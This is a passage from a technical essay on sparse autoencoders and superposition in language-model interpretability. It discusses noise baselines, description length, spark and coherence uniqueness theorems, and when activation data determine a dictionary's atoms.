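Jeong and Kim (2009), in *Sparse Linear Representation*, showed that if the number of atoms grows exponentially with n, however slowly, then every vector is approximately sparse in a well-chosen dictionary. The smallest achievable error is about m^(−2k/n) of the squared length. They prove this by picking the best single atom for x, subtracting it, and repeating the process on what remains, with each step shrinking the error by the same factor. They point out that in this setting there is no true representation to find, and that a good dictionary should offer several codes of similar quality for the same vector, which is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to read features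 off the code.

### Activations with uneven variance

Isotropic noise is a poor baseline because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, which alone makes them easier to fit than the noise.

Suppose Gaussian noise in 768 dimensions has 90% of its variance in 80 directions. We can pair these directions to define 40 planes and place 102 atoms evenly around the circle in each plane, for a total of 4,080 atoms. To encode a vector, we use the atom in each plane closest in angle to the vector's projection, which is never more than 1.8° away. With 40 active atoms, this dictionary captures almost 90% of the variance, far above the 54% limit for isotropic noise, even though the data contain no sparse features.

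A fairer comparison is therefore with Gaussian noise that has the same mean and covariance as the activations. A researcher would generate as many noise vectors as there are activations, train a dictionary with the same m and k on each set, and compare the errors on vectors not used in training. If the activations are no easier to fit than the noise, their uneven variance is enough to explain the fit. If they are easier, they have some structure beyond their covariance, though it could be clusters or a curve rather than superposition.

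In *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, Deng, Tao and Benton (2023) tried to estimate how many features are active in a typical vector. Counting nonzero coefficients overestimated the number. Their preferred measure divides the loss from fitting a sparse dictionary by the sparsity penalty's weight times the average size of the largest coefficient. On synthetic data with a known number of active features, this measure tracked the true number up to about 20 and then levelled off. It also distinguished sparse data from three controls: Gaussian noise, noise with occasional very long vectors, and vectors with random entries of +1 or −1.

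They then applied it to token embeddings from three families of models. Token embeddings are the vectors that a language model assigns to tokens before any further processing. All of them scored much lower than Gaussian noise, which means they were sparser. The later layers of four small BERT models (an early family from Google) were also sparse by this measure.

But Deng and colleagues gave their controls equal variance in every direction, so the gap they found could reflect sparse features, uneven variance or both. Using noise with the same covariance as the embeddings as a control would help distinguish these explanations. I expect some of the gap would remain, but their experiment can't show how much.

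Failing the comparison wouldn't refute superposition either. As the same authors note, when features greatly outnumber dimensions, sparse data start to look Gaussian.

### Testing on new data

The limits on fitting noise assume that the atoms don't depend on the vector being fitted. Training a dictionary on the vectors breaks this assumption. In the extreme case, a dictionary with a separate atom for every vector fits a million random vectors in 768 dimensions with no error.

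The usual remedy is to keep some vectors out of training and measure the fit on those. For a new random vector, the closest of the million memorised atoms captures only about 3% of the squared length, but a code that uses 40 atoms can capture up to about 75%. Because a memorised dictionary can score well above zero this way, a researcher should compare a held-out score with the score for noise at the same m and k.

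Memorisation is harder to detect when the data are structured. In the layer with 100 on-off features, four of them active on every input, a dictionary that memorises a million random inputs contains 22.5% of the 3,921,225 possible vectors, so it fits 22.5% of new inputs exactly. For nearly all the others, it contains a vector with three of the four features right, which captures 9/16 of the squared length. With one active atom per input, the dictionary therefore captures about 66% of the squared length on average. After 20 million inputs, it contains over 99% of the possible vectors and passes the test almost perfectly.

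The dictionary of 4,950 pairs also passes a test on held-out data, because any new set of four features still splits into two pairs. Such a test can catch a dictionary that fits only the sample it came from, but not a wrong one that works equally well on everything the layer produces.

### Charging for the dictionary

Description length deals with more of these cases. Imagine sending the activations to someone else, to within an agreed error. We have to send the dictionary once and then a code for each vector, so the total cost is

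bits for the dictionary + bits for the N codes.

The minimum description length principle is to prefer whichever dictionary makes this total smallest. Ayonrinde and colleagues define the description length of an SAE this way, but then drop the first term, because a fixed dictionary's share of the total becomes negligible as the data set grows. That is reasonable for an ordinary SAE. At 7 bits per number, the GPT-2 SAE's 25,000 atoms take about 134 million bits, or 134 bits per vector when spread over a million vectors.

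It isn't reasonable for a dictionary that gains an atom with every vector. The objector's codes for 40 billion vectors took only 42 bits each, but each atom takes 5,376 bits at the same precision. The total is 5,418 bits per vector, slightly more than sending the activations with no dictionary at all. (The SAE's 1,405 bits per code buy a less accurate reconstruction, so the comparison flatters it somewhat.)

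We can use the 100 on-off features to see what happens with merged atoms. Suppose we send a million vectors and use 8 bits for each of the 100 numbers in an atom. The coefficients never vary, so the code only has to identify which atoms are active.

| Dictionary | Atoms (million bits) | Codes (million bits) | Total (million bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single features | 0.08 | 21.90 | 21.98 |
| Pairs | 3.96 | 23.49 | 27.45 |
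| Sets of four | 3,136.98 | 21.90 | 3,158.88 |

Merging features makes the codes sparser but no shorter. There are 3,921,225 ways to choose four features out of 100, and the dictionary of four-feature sets has that many atoms, so specifying a choice takes the same number of bits with either dictionary. Codes that use pairs are slightly longer, because each vector splits into pairs in three ways and the code must also specify which. The true dictionary therefore gives the shortest total description, because it has fewer atoms to describe, whereas the usual SAE penalty is lower for the merged dictionaries.

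This result depends on using an efficient code. The rougher formula used earlier, k(B + log₂ m) with B = 7, uses 7 bits for every coefficient even though the coefficients are always the same. It would give the pairs the shorter description once there were more than about 242,000 vectors, even after counting the bits needed to describe the atoms. Anyone who uses description length to choose a dictionary has to check that the result isn't due to an inefficient code.

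The principle can also favour merging for a better reason. Ayonrinde and colleagues compare separate and merged atoms for two on-off features by summing the entropy of each atom's activity, the average number of bits needed to send it. If each feature is present 10% of the time and they are independent, separate atoms need 0.94 bits per input and merged ones 0.95. If they instead occur together 9% of the time, merging reduces the total to 0.60. So minimising description length merges features that usually occur together, even if later layers of the network use them separately.

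They also used the method to choose among their SAEs for handwritten digits, rounding the coefficients to about 5 bits each and calculating the entropy of the codes. The SAE that needed the fewest bits had atoms that looked like pen strokes. SAEs with fragments of digits used too many coefficients, and those with whole digits needed too many bits to identify the active atom. The result is encouraging, but selecting one SAE required training a collection of them, and images of digits are much simpler than a language model's activations.

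Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) had already proposed defining features as the simplest factorisation of the activations, with simplicity measured by the total information in the dictionary and the codes. In tests on synthetic data, the researchers randomly projected sparse vectors into 32 dimensions and fitted dictionaries of various sizes. When they plotted error against total information, the curve "bounced" at the true number of features. They thought such bounces in real data would be significant evidence that real features exist.

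The digit experiment produced a similar bounce. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports a less encouraging result for language models, a smooth trade-off between sparsity and accuracy with no bump or knee. The paper takes this as some evidence that no single sparse decomposition is correct, but says that confirming it would take many more experiments. It varied the sparsity penalty and didn't measure total information, so there could still be a bounce of the kind Anthropic described.

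### The objector's reply

An objector can accept all of this and still reply that the superposition hypothesis, as usually stated, doesn't fix m, k or the error. Elhage and colleagues required more features than dimensions, with few active at once, but didn't say how many more or how few. Deng and colleagues' formal statement uses an approximate equality and requires k to be much smaller than n, but it gives no numbers. Shi and colleagues adopt a stricter definition that requires a stated error tolerance, but the researcher still chooses the tolerance and supplies the features.

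Suppose a dictionary of 4,096 atoms fails to fit some layer. A defender of the hypothesis can try 16 million atoms, allow more of them to be active, or accept a larger error. The constructions behind the objection guarantee that loosening the limits in these ways will eventually produce a fit, so each failure refutes only that choice of limits, not the hypothesis.

This criticism seems right when applied to the general hypothesis. It doesn't apply to a researcher who states the limits in advance and reports the results for matched noise under the same limits, because that researcher's claim could have turned out false. But the hypothesis gives little help in choosing the limits. Part of its original appeal was that the number of nearly orthogonal directions grows exponentially with n, which leaves room for an enormous number of features. Jeong and Kim also needed a dictionary that grows exponentially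 to make every vector approximately sparse.

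## If the directions are known, when is the sparse code unique?

Even if we have the right dictionary, each activation vector has infinitely many codes when the dictionary is overcomplete. If several of these codes are equally sparse, we can't determine from the dictionary which of the network's features are active on a given input. In the 1990s and 2000s, signal processing researchers worked out the conditions under which only one of the codes is sparse.

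### The spark theorem

The answer depends on the dictionary's spark, the smallest number of its atoms that are linearly dependent. Atoms are linearly dependent if some combination of them, with coefficients that aren't all zero, equals the zero vector. The theorem is:

If a code for x has fewer than spark(A)/2 nonzero coefficients, every other code for x has more than spark(A)/2.

To prove it, let a and b be two different codes for x. Then Aa = Ab, so A(a − b) = 0. The nonzero entries of a − b combine some atoms into the zero vector, and by definition that takes at least spark(A) atoms. But an entry of a − b can be nonzero only where a or b is nonzero. So

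(nonzeros in a) + (nonzeros in b) ≥ spark(A),

and if a has fewer than spark(A)/2, b must have more.

Every k-sparse code is therefore the only k-sparse code for its vector if the spark is greater than 2k. The converse also holds. If some set of at most 2k atoms is linearly dependent, we can split the combination that gives zero into two parts with at most k atoms each, then move one part to the other side of the equation. This gives two different k-sparse codes for the same vector. *Continuous Donoho-Elad Spark Uncertainty Principle* (2025) restates the theorem with the condition that the spark is greater than 2k.

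Gorodnitsky and Rao (1997), in *Sparse Signal Reconstruction from Limited Data Using FOCUSS*, gave an early version of the theorem for dictionaries in which any n atoms are linearly independent. Donoho and Elad proved the general theorem in 2003 and coined the word "spark". Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009) point out in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals* that the same quantity had already appeared under other names, including in psychometrics and the theory of error-correcting codes.

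The three atoms at 120° in a plane have spark 3, because no two of them are parallel but all three add up to zero. A 1-sparse code is therefore the unique sparsest code for its vector. The next-sparsest code for d₁ is (0, −1, −1), and together the two codes have exactly three nonzero coefficients, the fewest the theorem allows. Codes with two nonzero coefficients aren't unique. For example, the vector 2d₁ + d₂ has three such codes.

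Merged atoms can reduce the spark to 3 in any number of dimensions. Suppose a dictionary has one atom for "cat", one for "car" and one for "cat and car", which points along the sum of the other two. A picture with cat at strength 2 and car at strength 1 then has the same activation vector as one with cat at strength 1 and the combination at strength 1. Each code has two nonzero coefficients, both positive, so the ReLU in an SAE doesn't rule out either code. The 4,950 pair atoms from the layer with 100 on-off features have a spark of 4, which still guarantees uniqueness only for k = 1.

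At the other extreme, the spark can't exceed n + 1, because any n + 1 vectors in n dimensions are linearly dependent. Atoms with random Gaussian entries reach this maximum with probability 1. In 768 dimensions their spark is 769, so every code with up to 384 active atoms is the unique sparsest code for its vector. This limit is the same for 4,096 atoms as for 25 million, which is a reason to be a little suspicious of it.

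It is also very hard to confirm for a particular dictionary. Computing the spark is NP-hard, as *New results on sparse representations in unions of orthonormal bases* (2024) notes, so no known efficient method works for every dictionary. Checking 40-sparse codes by brute force would mean testing every set of 80 atoms out of 4,096, about 10¹⁷⁰ sets in all.

### A condition that is easier to check

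Mutual coherence, written μ, is the largest absolute cosine between two different atoms. For 4,096 atoms, that means computing about 8.4 million cosines, which takes a computer almost no time. The coherence gives a lower limit on the spark:

spark(A) ≥ 1 + 1/μ.

The reason is that a set of atoms can cancel out only if the others can cancel the one with the largest coefficient. Suppose p atoms of length 1 combine to give zero, and let c be the largest coefficient in absolute value. Take the dot product of the whole combination with that atom. The atom itself contributes c, and each of the p − 1 others contributes at most μ|c|. For the total to be zero, (p − 1)μ must be at least 1, so p is at least 1 + 1/μ. Combined with the spark theorem, this means that a code is the unique sparsest one if its number of active atoms k satisfies

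k < (1 + 1/μ)/2.

Below this limit, practical methods also find the code. Bruckstein and colleagues prove this for orthogonal matching pursuit and for minimising the sum of absolute coefficients, which the usual SAE penalty also uses. Orthogonal matching pursuit picks the atom with the largest dot product with x, subtracts the best fit, and repeats on what remains. On the first step, the active atom with the largest coefficient c has a dot product of at least |c|(1 − (k − 1)μ) with x, while an inactive atom has at most |c|kμ. The first bound is larger exactly when k is below the limit, so the method starts with an atom that belongs in the code. The same argument covers each later step.

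Unfortunately, μ can't be very small in an overcomplete dictionary. The m by m matrix AᵀA contains the dot products of all pairs of atoms. Its diagonal entries are all 1 and its rank is at most n, which forces the squares of its entries to add up to at least m²/n. The diagonal supplies only m of that total, so the m(m − 1) other entries must supply the rest, and none of their squares exceeds μ². Rearranging gives the Welch bound:

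μ ≥ √((m − n) / (n(m − 1))).

For n = 768 and m = 4,096, μ can't be lower than about 0.033 (the Welch bound), so coherence can certify uniqueness only for codes with up to k = 15 active atoms. Random atoms typically have a μ of about 0.19, which certifies codes only up to k = 3. Adding atoms raises the Welch bound towards 1/√n, so in general coherence can't certify codes with much more than √n/2 active atoms. SAEs for layers of this size often have dozens of active atoms, which is too many for coherence to certify however the atoms are arranged.

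The informal version of superposition relies on nearly orthogonal directions to keep the features apart. Near-orthogonality does keep them apart, but by itself it guarantees a unique sparse code only up to around 15 active features, which is a difficulty for this version.

### Why the limits are so far apart

For the same 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, coherence can guarantee uniqueness for at most 15 active atoms, and spark for at most 384. *On the stable recovery of the sparsest overcomplete representations* gives a similar comparison for 1,000 atoms in 500 dimensions, where the limits are 11 and 250. Much of the gap arises because the coherence bound is based on a worst case in which every pair of atoms overlaps as much as the worst pair, and all the overlaps line up to cancel a single atom. In a random dictionary, most overlaps are much smaller than the largest one and have mixed signs.

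But some dictionaries with low coherence do have a small spark. *The Sparsity Gap* (Tropp, 2010) uses the example of spikes and sine waves. A spike is a signal that is zero except at one moment, and a sine wave spreads evenly over all moments. For signals with 784 (complex) entries, the 784 spikes and 784 sine waves form a dictionary with a coherence of only 1/28. Yet a row of 28 evenly spaced spikes is exactly a sum of 28 sine waves, so it has two entirely different codes of the same size. Coherence guarantees a unique code here for k up to 14, and no guarantee that covers every signal can reach k = 28.

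The row of spikes is a special case, though. If we change the heights of the spikes at random, the signal can no longer be written as a sum of so few sine waves. Tropp's result makes this precise for generic signals, whose coefficients are drawn at random from a continuous distribution.

In three dimensions, each pair of atoms spans a plane, and any two of these planes meet in at least a line. A vector on that line has two codes with two active atoms each. But unless the planes coincide, a vector chosen at random from the first plane has zero probability of lying on the line, so its code is unique. In general, another set of k atoms can give a generic vector a second code only if its span contains the whole span of the original k atoms. If any n atoms in n dimensions are linearly independent, this never happens for k below n. Almost every vector with 767 active atoms in 768 dimensions therefore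 has a unique sparsest code. Uniqueness for all vectors, without exception, holds only up to about half as many active atoms.

Sparse codes over the pair atoms are also less ambiguous for generic vectors. If the pairs (3, 17) and (42, 88) are active with different strengths, the three-way tie between splits disappears, because any other pair would give the same strength to two features whose strengths differ.

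Since nobody can check that every n atoms are independent, Tropp also proved a version with conditions that a computer can test. The atoms must cover all directions evenly (the squares of any unit vector's dot products with them add up to m/n), and μ must be at most c/log m for some constant c. If k is at most cn/log m, then for all but a fraction of about 1/m of the possible supports, a generic vector with that support has a unique sparsest code. This limit on k grows almost in proportion to n, rather than to its square root. With 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, n/log m is about 92, but Tropp doesn't give a value for c, so we can't tell whether a 40-sparse code is within the limit.

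Rivals that use entirely different atoms also need many more of them. If the k active atoms are linearly independent, Tropp shows that a generic vector has no code of size t on a separate set of atoms unless

k + t > √k/μ.

With 40 active atoms and the smallest possible coherence, a rival code would need at least 155 atoms. But at a coherence of 0.19, which is typical of random atoms, the inequality holds for every t, so it doesn't rule out any rival code.

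This seems to me the most useful uniqueness result for superposition, because the hypothesis is about the activations a network typically produces, and one unusual vector with two codes would hardly refute it. But the result makes strong assumptions about typical activations. Features of real text don't occur in random combinations, and on-off features don't vary continuously in strength.

### Noise and restricted isometry

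All of this assumes that the dictionary reproduces x exactly. Two atoms in a plane that are 0.1° apart aren't parallel, so under the theorem they are perfectly distinguishable. But activating one instead of the other moves x by less than 0.2% of its length, so a tiny amount of noise could make us choose the wrong feature.

Once we allow an error, we also can't expect the sparse code to be strictly unique. Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov (2006), in *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise*, point out that we can usually adjust the coefficients slightly on the same support and stay within the allowed error. We should instead require stability, meaning that any two sparse codes that fit x well must be close to each other.

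Suppose two k-sparse codes, a and b, each reproduce x to within ε. Their difference has at most 2k nonzero coefficients, and A(a − b) has length at most 2ε. Let σ be the smallest factor by which A can shrink any code with at most 2k nonzero coefficients. Then

‖a − b‖ ≤ 2ε/σ.

If the spark is greater than 2k, σ is positive and this limit is finite. *On the stable recovery of the sparsest overcomplete representations* concludes from essentially this argument that every unique sparse code is stable. That is true, but σ can be very small. It is around a thousandth for a typical set of 768 random atoms in 768 dimensions, and far smaller for the worst such set chosen from 4,096 atoms. The guarantee for 384 active atoms therefore allows an error in x to grow more than a thousandfold in the code, which makes it useless in practice for real activations.

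Coherence gives a usable limit when k is small. Donoho and colleagues show that σ² is at least 1 − (2k − 1)μ. At the smallest possible μ for our dictionary, two codes with 5 active atoms can differ by at most 2.4ε, and two with 15 by at most 8.4ε. They also prove that if the true code is sparse enough and one deliberately overstates the noise, the code with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients within the allowed error contains only atoms from the true code, though it may miss some. This result addresses a habit they describe across science of fitting a sparse model to noisy data and then assuming its terms are dependable.

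To get further than coherence allows, we need to control σ directly. A dictionary has the restricted isometry property for 2k atoms if there is a number δ below 1 such that

(1 − δ)‖u‖² ≤ ‖Au‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖u‖²

for every code u with at most 2k nonzero coefficients. Then σ is at least √(1 − δ), so the property gives both uniqueness and stability. With δ = 0.5, two codes can differ by at most 2.8ε.

Even that bound may not help much when errors are as large as those SAEs make. The GPT-2 SAE that explains 93% of the variance leaves an error of about 26% of a typical vector's length, measured from the average activation. With δ = 0.5, the bound would let two equally good codes differ by as much as three-quarters of the typical vector's length.

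The property is also hard to check because it must hold for every set of 2k atoms, and certifying it is NP-hard. A researcher can disprove it by finding one bad set, through random tests or a deliberate search, but failing to find one doesn't prove it. For a random dictionary, one can prove that the property probably holds without examining any particular set. With 4,096 Gaussian atoms in 768 dimensions, the standard argument shows that σ probably stays above 0.2 for k up to 10, but it gives no guarantee at k = 40. Trained atoms aren't random, so the argument doesn't apply to them.

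### A dictionary designed for uniqueness

Another option is to restrict the dictionary so that a proof becomes possible. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Mendoza-Smith does this by allowing each atom nonzero entries in only d of the n positions. The positions are chosen at random before training, and training adjusts only the values. In the main experiments, n is 512, m is 4,096, k is 64 and d is as low as 7.

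The proof relies on small sets of atoms touching many different positions. For a set of atoms to cancel out, every position that one of them touches must also have a nonzero entry from another. If the atoms rarely share positions, this can't happen. The choice of positions is an expander if every set of s atoms, for s up to 2k, touches at least (1 − ε)ds positions, where ε now measures how much they collide. The values matter too, because an atom with nearly all its weight on one shared position is easier to cancel. Mendoza-Smith measures this with β, which is √d times the largest absolute entry in any atom. It equals 1 when all the nonzero entries are the same size and is larger otherwise. The theorem is that if

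2β²ε < 1,

then the spark is greater than 2k, and every k-sparse code is unique.

The trained dictionaries don't meet this condition. Mendoza-Smith estimated 2β²ε across the whole range of settings and found it was always well above 1. The paper presents the theorem as motivation for the design, not as a guarantee about the trained models. With k = 64 and d = 7, the condition requires every set of 128 atoms to touch more than 448 of the 512 positions, even if β is 1, but a typical random set touches only about 424. With d = 50, it requires more than 3,200 positions, which is impossible. The theorem does cover small enough values of k, but certifying that a given choice of positions is an expander is also NP-hard.

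The restriction also makes the fit worse. On activations from Pythia-70M, a small open language model, the d = 7 dictionary had a relative error of 0.54, against 0.34 for an ordinary SAE. Some of the error in these SAEs comes from the encoder, which computes the code in one step. Replacing the encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit, with the same restricted dictionaries and number of active atoms, cut the error by 15 to 25%. So even if a dictionary has only one best sparse code, the SAE's encoder may return a different one.

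### Unique codes in the wrong dictionary

Defenders of superposition can use these theorems to answer one version of the non-uniqueness objection. Sparsity can pick out one code from infinitely many, so having more atoms than dimensions doesn't by itself make the active features ambiguous. For typical vectors and small errors, this plausibly holds with a realistic number of active features.

But the objector's dictionaries pass the same tests. A dictionary with one atom for each activation vector just memorises the data, but if no two of the vectors are parallel, its spark is at least 3, so the theorem guarantees that every 1-sparse code is unique. In the layer with 100 on-off features, each activation vector has exactly one code in the true dictionary, with four active atoms, and exactly one 1-sparse code in the dictionary of sets of four. The spark theorem applies to each dictionary separately,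 so it can't be used to choose between them.

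## If the directions are unknown, when do the data fix them?

The spark theorem gives a condition under which a vector has only one sparse code in a given dictionary. But researchers who study a trained network have only the activation vectors and must find the atoms and the codes together, so two quite different dictionaries might each give every vector a unique code. The main reply to the triviality objection is a group of theorems showing that, if the codes are varied enough, only one dictionary of a given size reproduces the data exactly at a given sparsity.

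A dictionary is identifiable if the data fix everything about it except the order and scale of its atoms. The data can't fix those, because we can always list the atoms in a different order, or double an atom's length and halve its coefficients, without changing the reconstruction.

### The first theorem and its assumptions

Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein proved an early theorem of this kind in 2006. They compared two dictionaries, A and B, with m atoms each, which both reproduce the same vectors exactly with k-sparse codes. In *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, Hillar and Sommer (2011) list what the theorem assumes:

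- Both dictionaries have a spark greater than 2k.
- Every code, in either dictionary, has exactly k nonzero coefficients.
- In both dictionaries, every possible support of k atoms occurs in at least k + 1 codes.
- Any k + 1 codes with the same support span k dimensions, and any k + 1 codes with different supports span k + 1.

It follows that A and B contain the same atoms, up to order and scale. The last assumption is that the codes vary enough. If k = 2, three codes that use the same pair of atoms must not all be multiples of one another, so the strengths of the two atoms have to vary separately. Three codes that don't all use the same pair must not lie in a common plane.

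Each of these assumptions also restricts the rival dictionary, B, and the objector never agreed to that. A dictionary with atoms for "cat", "car" and "cat and car" has a spark of 3, so the theorem doesn't exclude it when k = 2. Cohen and Gillis (2018) make a related complaint in *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning*. In their version of the theorem, no k-dimensional subspace may contain k + 1 of the data vectors unless k of A's atoms span it. They accept that this isn't restrictive in practice, but say it "basically means that uniqueness is assumed from the start". *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026), which covers SAEs, still derives a result of the older type by admitting only dictionaries whose spark is large enough.

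### Hillar and Sommer's theorem

Hillar and Sommer removed the restrictions on the rival dictionary. Suppose A has m atoms and a spark greater than 2k, and suppose the data contain enough vectors on every support of k atoms, with any k vectors on the same support linearly independent. Then any dictionary with m atoms that reproduces the data exactly with k-sparse codes has the same atoms and the same codes as A, up to order and scale. The theorem assumes nothing about the rival's spark, and its proof rules out parallel atoms in the rival without assuming their absence.

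Nothing here requires m to be at most n. By contrast, Shi and colleagues mention an identifiability theorem for linear representations that assumes as many features as dimensions, which excludes superposition.

The proof is easy when k = 1. Suppose the data contain one vector along each of the atoms d₁, …, d_m. A rival with atoms b₁, …, b_m also reproduces each of these vectors with one active atom, so each dᵢ is a multiple of some rival atom. If π(i) is the number of that atom, then

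dᵢ = cᵢ b_π(i),

and cᵢ isn't zero, because dᵢ isn't. Now suppose two different true atoms matched the same rival atom. They would both be multiples of it and therefore parallel to each other, but a spark greater than 2 rules out parallel atoms. So the m true atoms match m different rival atoms, and the rival has only m. Every rival atom is a true atom with a different length or sign.

Once we know that the atoms match, the codes follow for any k. We can rewrite the rival's code for x as a k-sparse code in A, and by the spark theorem x has only one such code.

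For larger k the data contain mixtures of atoms, so we can't match atoms directly. The proof first matches the subspaces that groups of k atoms span, then uses those matches to match single atoms. For example, suppose k = 2 and there are five atoms in four dimensions, any four of them linearly independent. The atoms form ten pairs, and each pair spans a plane. Suppose the data contain 20 vectors in each plane, no two of them parallel.

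The rival reproduces each of the 20 vectors in the plane of d₁ and d₂ with at most two of its own five atoms, which also form only ten pairs. By the pigeonhole principle, at least one rival pair reproduces two or more of these vectors. (Eleven vectors would have been enough.) Those two vectors aren't parallel, so they span the plane of d₁ and d₂. They also lie in the span of the rival pair, which is at most a plane, so the two planes are the same.

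The same argument applies to each of the ten true planes. Any three true atoms are linearly independent, so the ten planes are all different. They therefore match ten different rival pairs, and since there are only ten, every rival pair is matched.

The rival atom b₁ belongs to the rival pairs (b₁, b₂) and (b₁, b₃). Each pair spans one of the true planes, so b₁ lies in both planes. Two true pairs with no atom in common, such as (d₁, d₂) and (d₃, d₄), span planes that meet only at the origin, because those four atoms are linearly independent. (This step requires the spark to be greater than 4.) Since b₁ isn't zero, the two true pairs must share an atom, and their planes meet only along that atom's line. So b₁ is a multiple of a true atom. The same argument applies to the other four rival atoms. No two rival atoms can be multiples of the same true atom, because every rival pair spans a plane,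 so the five rival atoms match the five true atoms up to scale.

For general k, Hillar and Sommer prove the last step as a lemma about matrices. If every set of k atoms in A has the same span as some set of k atoms in B, then A and B have the same atoms up to order and scale. The proof shrinks the sets one atom at a time. If two rival sets of size k share k − 1 atoms, their spans overlap in at least k − 1 dimensions. The spark condition ensures that the spans of two true sets overlap only in the span of the atoms they share. So the two true sets with the same spans as the rival sets share exactly k − 1 atoms, and the spans match for sets of size k − 1. Repeating the argument matches the spans of single atoms.

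### How many vectors does the proof need?

The general version of the pigeonhole step uses k·C(m, k) vectors for each of the C(m, k) supports, so the total is

N = k·C(m, k)².

With five atoms and k = 2, this is 200. Hillar and Sommer show how to choose the coefficients without knowing A. For k = 2, we can use (α, α²) with a different nonzero α each time. This gives (1, 1), (2, 4), (3, 9) and so on, no two of which are parallel. The same 200 codes work for every dictionary with a large enough spark.

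Far fewer vectors are needed if the coefficients are random, but the guarantee then covers one particular dictionary and holds with probability 1. If we draw three vectors at random from each of the ten planes, 30 in all, then with probability 1 any three that lie in a common plane through the origin come from the same true pair. So no rival pair can account for more than three vectors. Ten rival pairs have to account for all 30, so each accounts for exactly three, and the planes match as before. In general this takes (k + 1)·C(m, k) vectors. It also partly answers Cohen and Gillis, because their non-degeneracy condition follows from the random coefficients and doesn't have to be assumed.

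If the supports are also random, we need enough vectors for every pair to appear at least three times. For 95% confidence, Hillar and Sommer's formula gives 600 vectors, while a direct calculation gives about 90. The formula's figure looks too high here because its derivation treats every way of dividing the vectors among the ten pairs as equally likely, whereas independent draws tend to spread more evenly across the pairs.

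Garfinkle and Hillar (2016) later found in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* that the data don't need to cover every support, which gives a third count.

| Vectors that suffice | m = 5, k = 2 | m = 4,096, k = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen codes on every support | 200 | 4 × 10¹⁹⁴ |
| Chosen codes on m supports | 55 | 5 × 10¹⁰¹ |
| Random strengths on every support | 30 | 1 × 10⁹⁸ |

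Nobody could collect the 10⁹⁸ samples in the last column. Gao and colleagues trained their largest SAE on about 4 × 10¹⁰ activation vectors. So for a dictionary of realistic size, these theorems don't certify any result that anyone has obtained or could obtain.

The proof doesn't show that 10⁹⁸ vectors are necessary. The bound is so large because the proof assumes the worst case for how a rival's codes are spread over its 3 × 10⁹⁶ supports, and requires enough vectors to fill those supports even then. Hillar and Sommer say that experiments succeed with less data than their estimates, and they leave the true requirement open. The only firm lower limit here comes from the earlier count of free numbers. With fewer than 4,316 vectors in 768 dimensions, the atoms can still vary. (For the five atoms, the corresponding minimum is eight.) The theorem does establish that enough varied data removes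 the ambiguity, so having more atoms than dimensions isn't in itself an obstacle to finding them.

Whether the data fix the dictionary depends on where the vectors lie as well as how many there are. Cohen and Gillis give an example with three atoms in three dimensions and k = 2, in which each of the three planes spanned by two atoms contains three data vectors. If the nine vectors are in special positions, a second dictionary fits them exactly. This refutes a 2005 theorem that said the dictionary would be unique in such cases, although randomly placed vectors would avoid the problem. If the nine vectors are instead divided four, three and two between the planes, the dictionary is always unique. Any other plane through the origin contains at most one of the four vectors, so another dictionary's three planes can't cover all four unless one of them is the right plane. The same argument then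 fixes the other two planes.

They also proved that, for dictionaries with no more atoms than dimensions, on the order of m³/(m − k)² well-spread vectors are enough. So in that case, at least, the combinatorial explosion came from the method of proof. Their result doesn't cover overcomplete dictionaries, which superposition requires.

### Fewer combinations of features

Real text surely doesn't contain every possible combination of 40 features, so it matters that Garfinkle and Hillar's result doesn't require most of them. Their main condition, the singleton intersection property, is that the supports containing a given atom have only that atom in common. They also require every atom to belong to the same number of supports, r.

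The coloured shapes from Chughtai and Bushnaq illustrate this. The four features, blue, red, square and circle, occur in only four of the six possible pairs, since nothing is both blue and red or both square and circular. Blue occurs with square and with circle, and those two pairs have only blue in common. The same goes for the other three features, so the condition holds with r = 2. If the features are either on or off, there are only four different activation vectors, and the merged dictionary, with one atom for each combination, fits them with one active at a time. If the strengths of colour and shape instead vary independently, and the four directions are linearly independent, each combination fills a plane. Seven vectors in each plane, no two parallel, are then enough for the theorem. The separate colours and shapes are the only four atoms that fit these 28 vectors with two active at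 a time.

So the merged dictionary in that example fits the data only because the strengths never vary. The theorem does not help with on-off features, because each support produces only one vector, however often it occurs.

Larger dictionaries can also need few supports. If we arrange the atoms in a circle, the runs of k consecutive atoms satisfy the condition, and there are only m of them. If m = 4,096 and k = 64, we can arrange the atoms in a 64 by 64 grid and use its rows and columns, which gives only 128 supports. Each support still needs an astronomical number of vectors, because the rival can use any of its own supports. Garfinkle and Hillar note that a practical amount of data would be enough if the rival used a limited number of supports. With 4,096 atoms and k = 40, if the rival used only 4,096 supports, it would take about 650 million vectors to fix the directions, fewer than Gao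 and colleagues used.

Restricting which atoms can be active together even relaxes the spark condition. One of Garfinkle and Hillar's examples has six atoms in five dimensions: e₁ to e₅, which are at right angles to each other, and v = e₁ + e₃ + e₅. Since e₁ + e₃ = v − e₅, this vector has two codes with two active atoms each, so the spark theorem doesn't apply. But if only neighbouring atoms around the circle e₁, …, e₅, v are ever active together, the vector's only permitted code is v − e₅, because e₅ and v are neighbours and e₁ and e₃ are not. With this restriction, the data still fix all six atoms.

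### Features that always occur together

If two atoms always occur together, every support that contains one also contains the other, and the singleton intersection property fails. The directions are then ambiguous, and a better proof wouldn't change that. In the earlier example of 600 features in 300 fixed pairs, any two directions in a pair's plane fit the data equally well, and they would still do so with more data of the same kind.

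The property also fails in a more common situation, where one feature implies another but not the reverse. Every picture of a spaniel is a picture of a dog, but plenty of dogs aren't spaniels. Let d₁ be the direction for "spaniel" and d₂ the direction for "dog". Whenever d₁ is active, d₂ is too, and for any number c

a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ = a₁(d₁ + c d₂) + (a₂ − c a₁)d₂.

We can therefore replace the spaniel atom with d₁ + c d₂ without making any code longer. Other breeds can fix the direction for "dog", but the data leave the direction for "spaniel" free to tilt towards or away from the "dog" direction. Requiring positive coefficients rules out some values of c but no negative ones. If a₂ is always the same multiple of a₁, one value of c makes the "dog" coefficient zero for every spaniel, which shortens the codes. This is the fault in SAEs described earlier, in which a specific atom is used in place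 of a general one.

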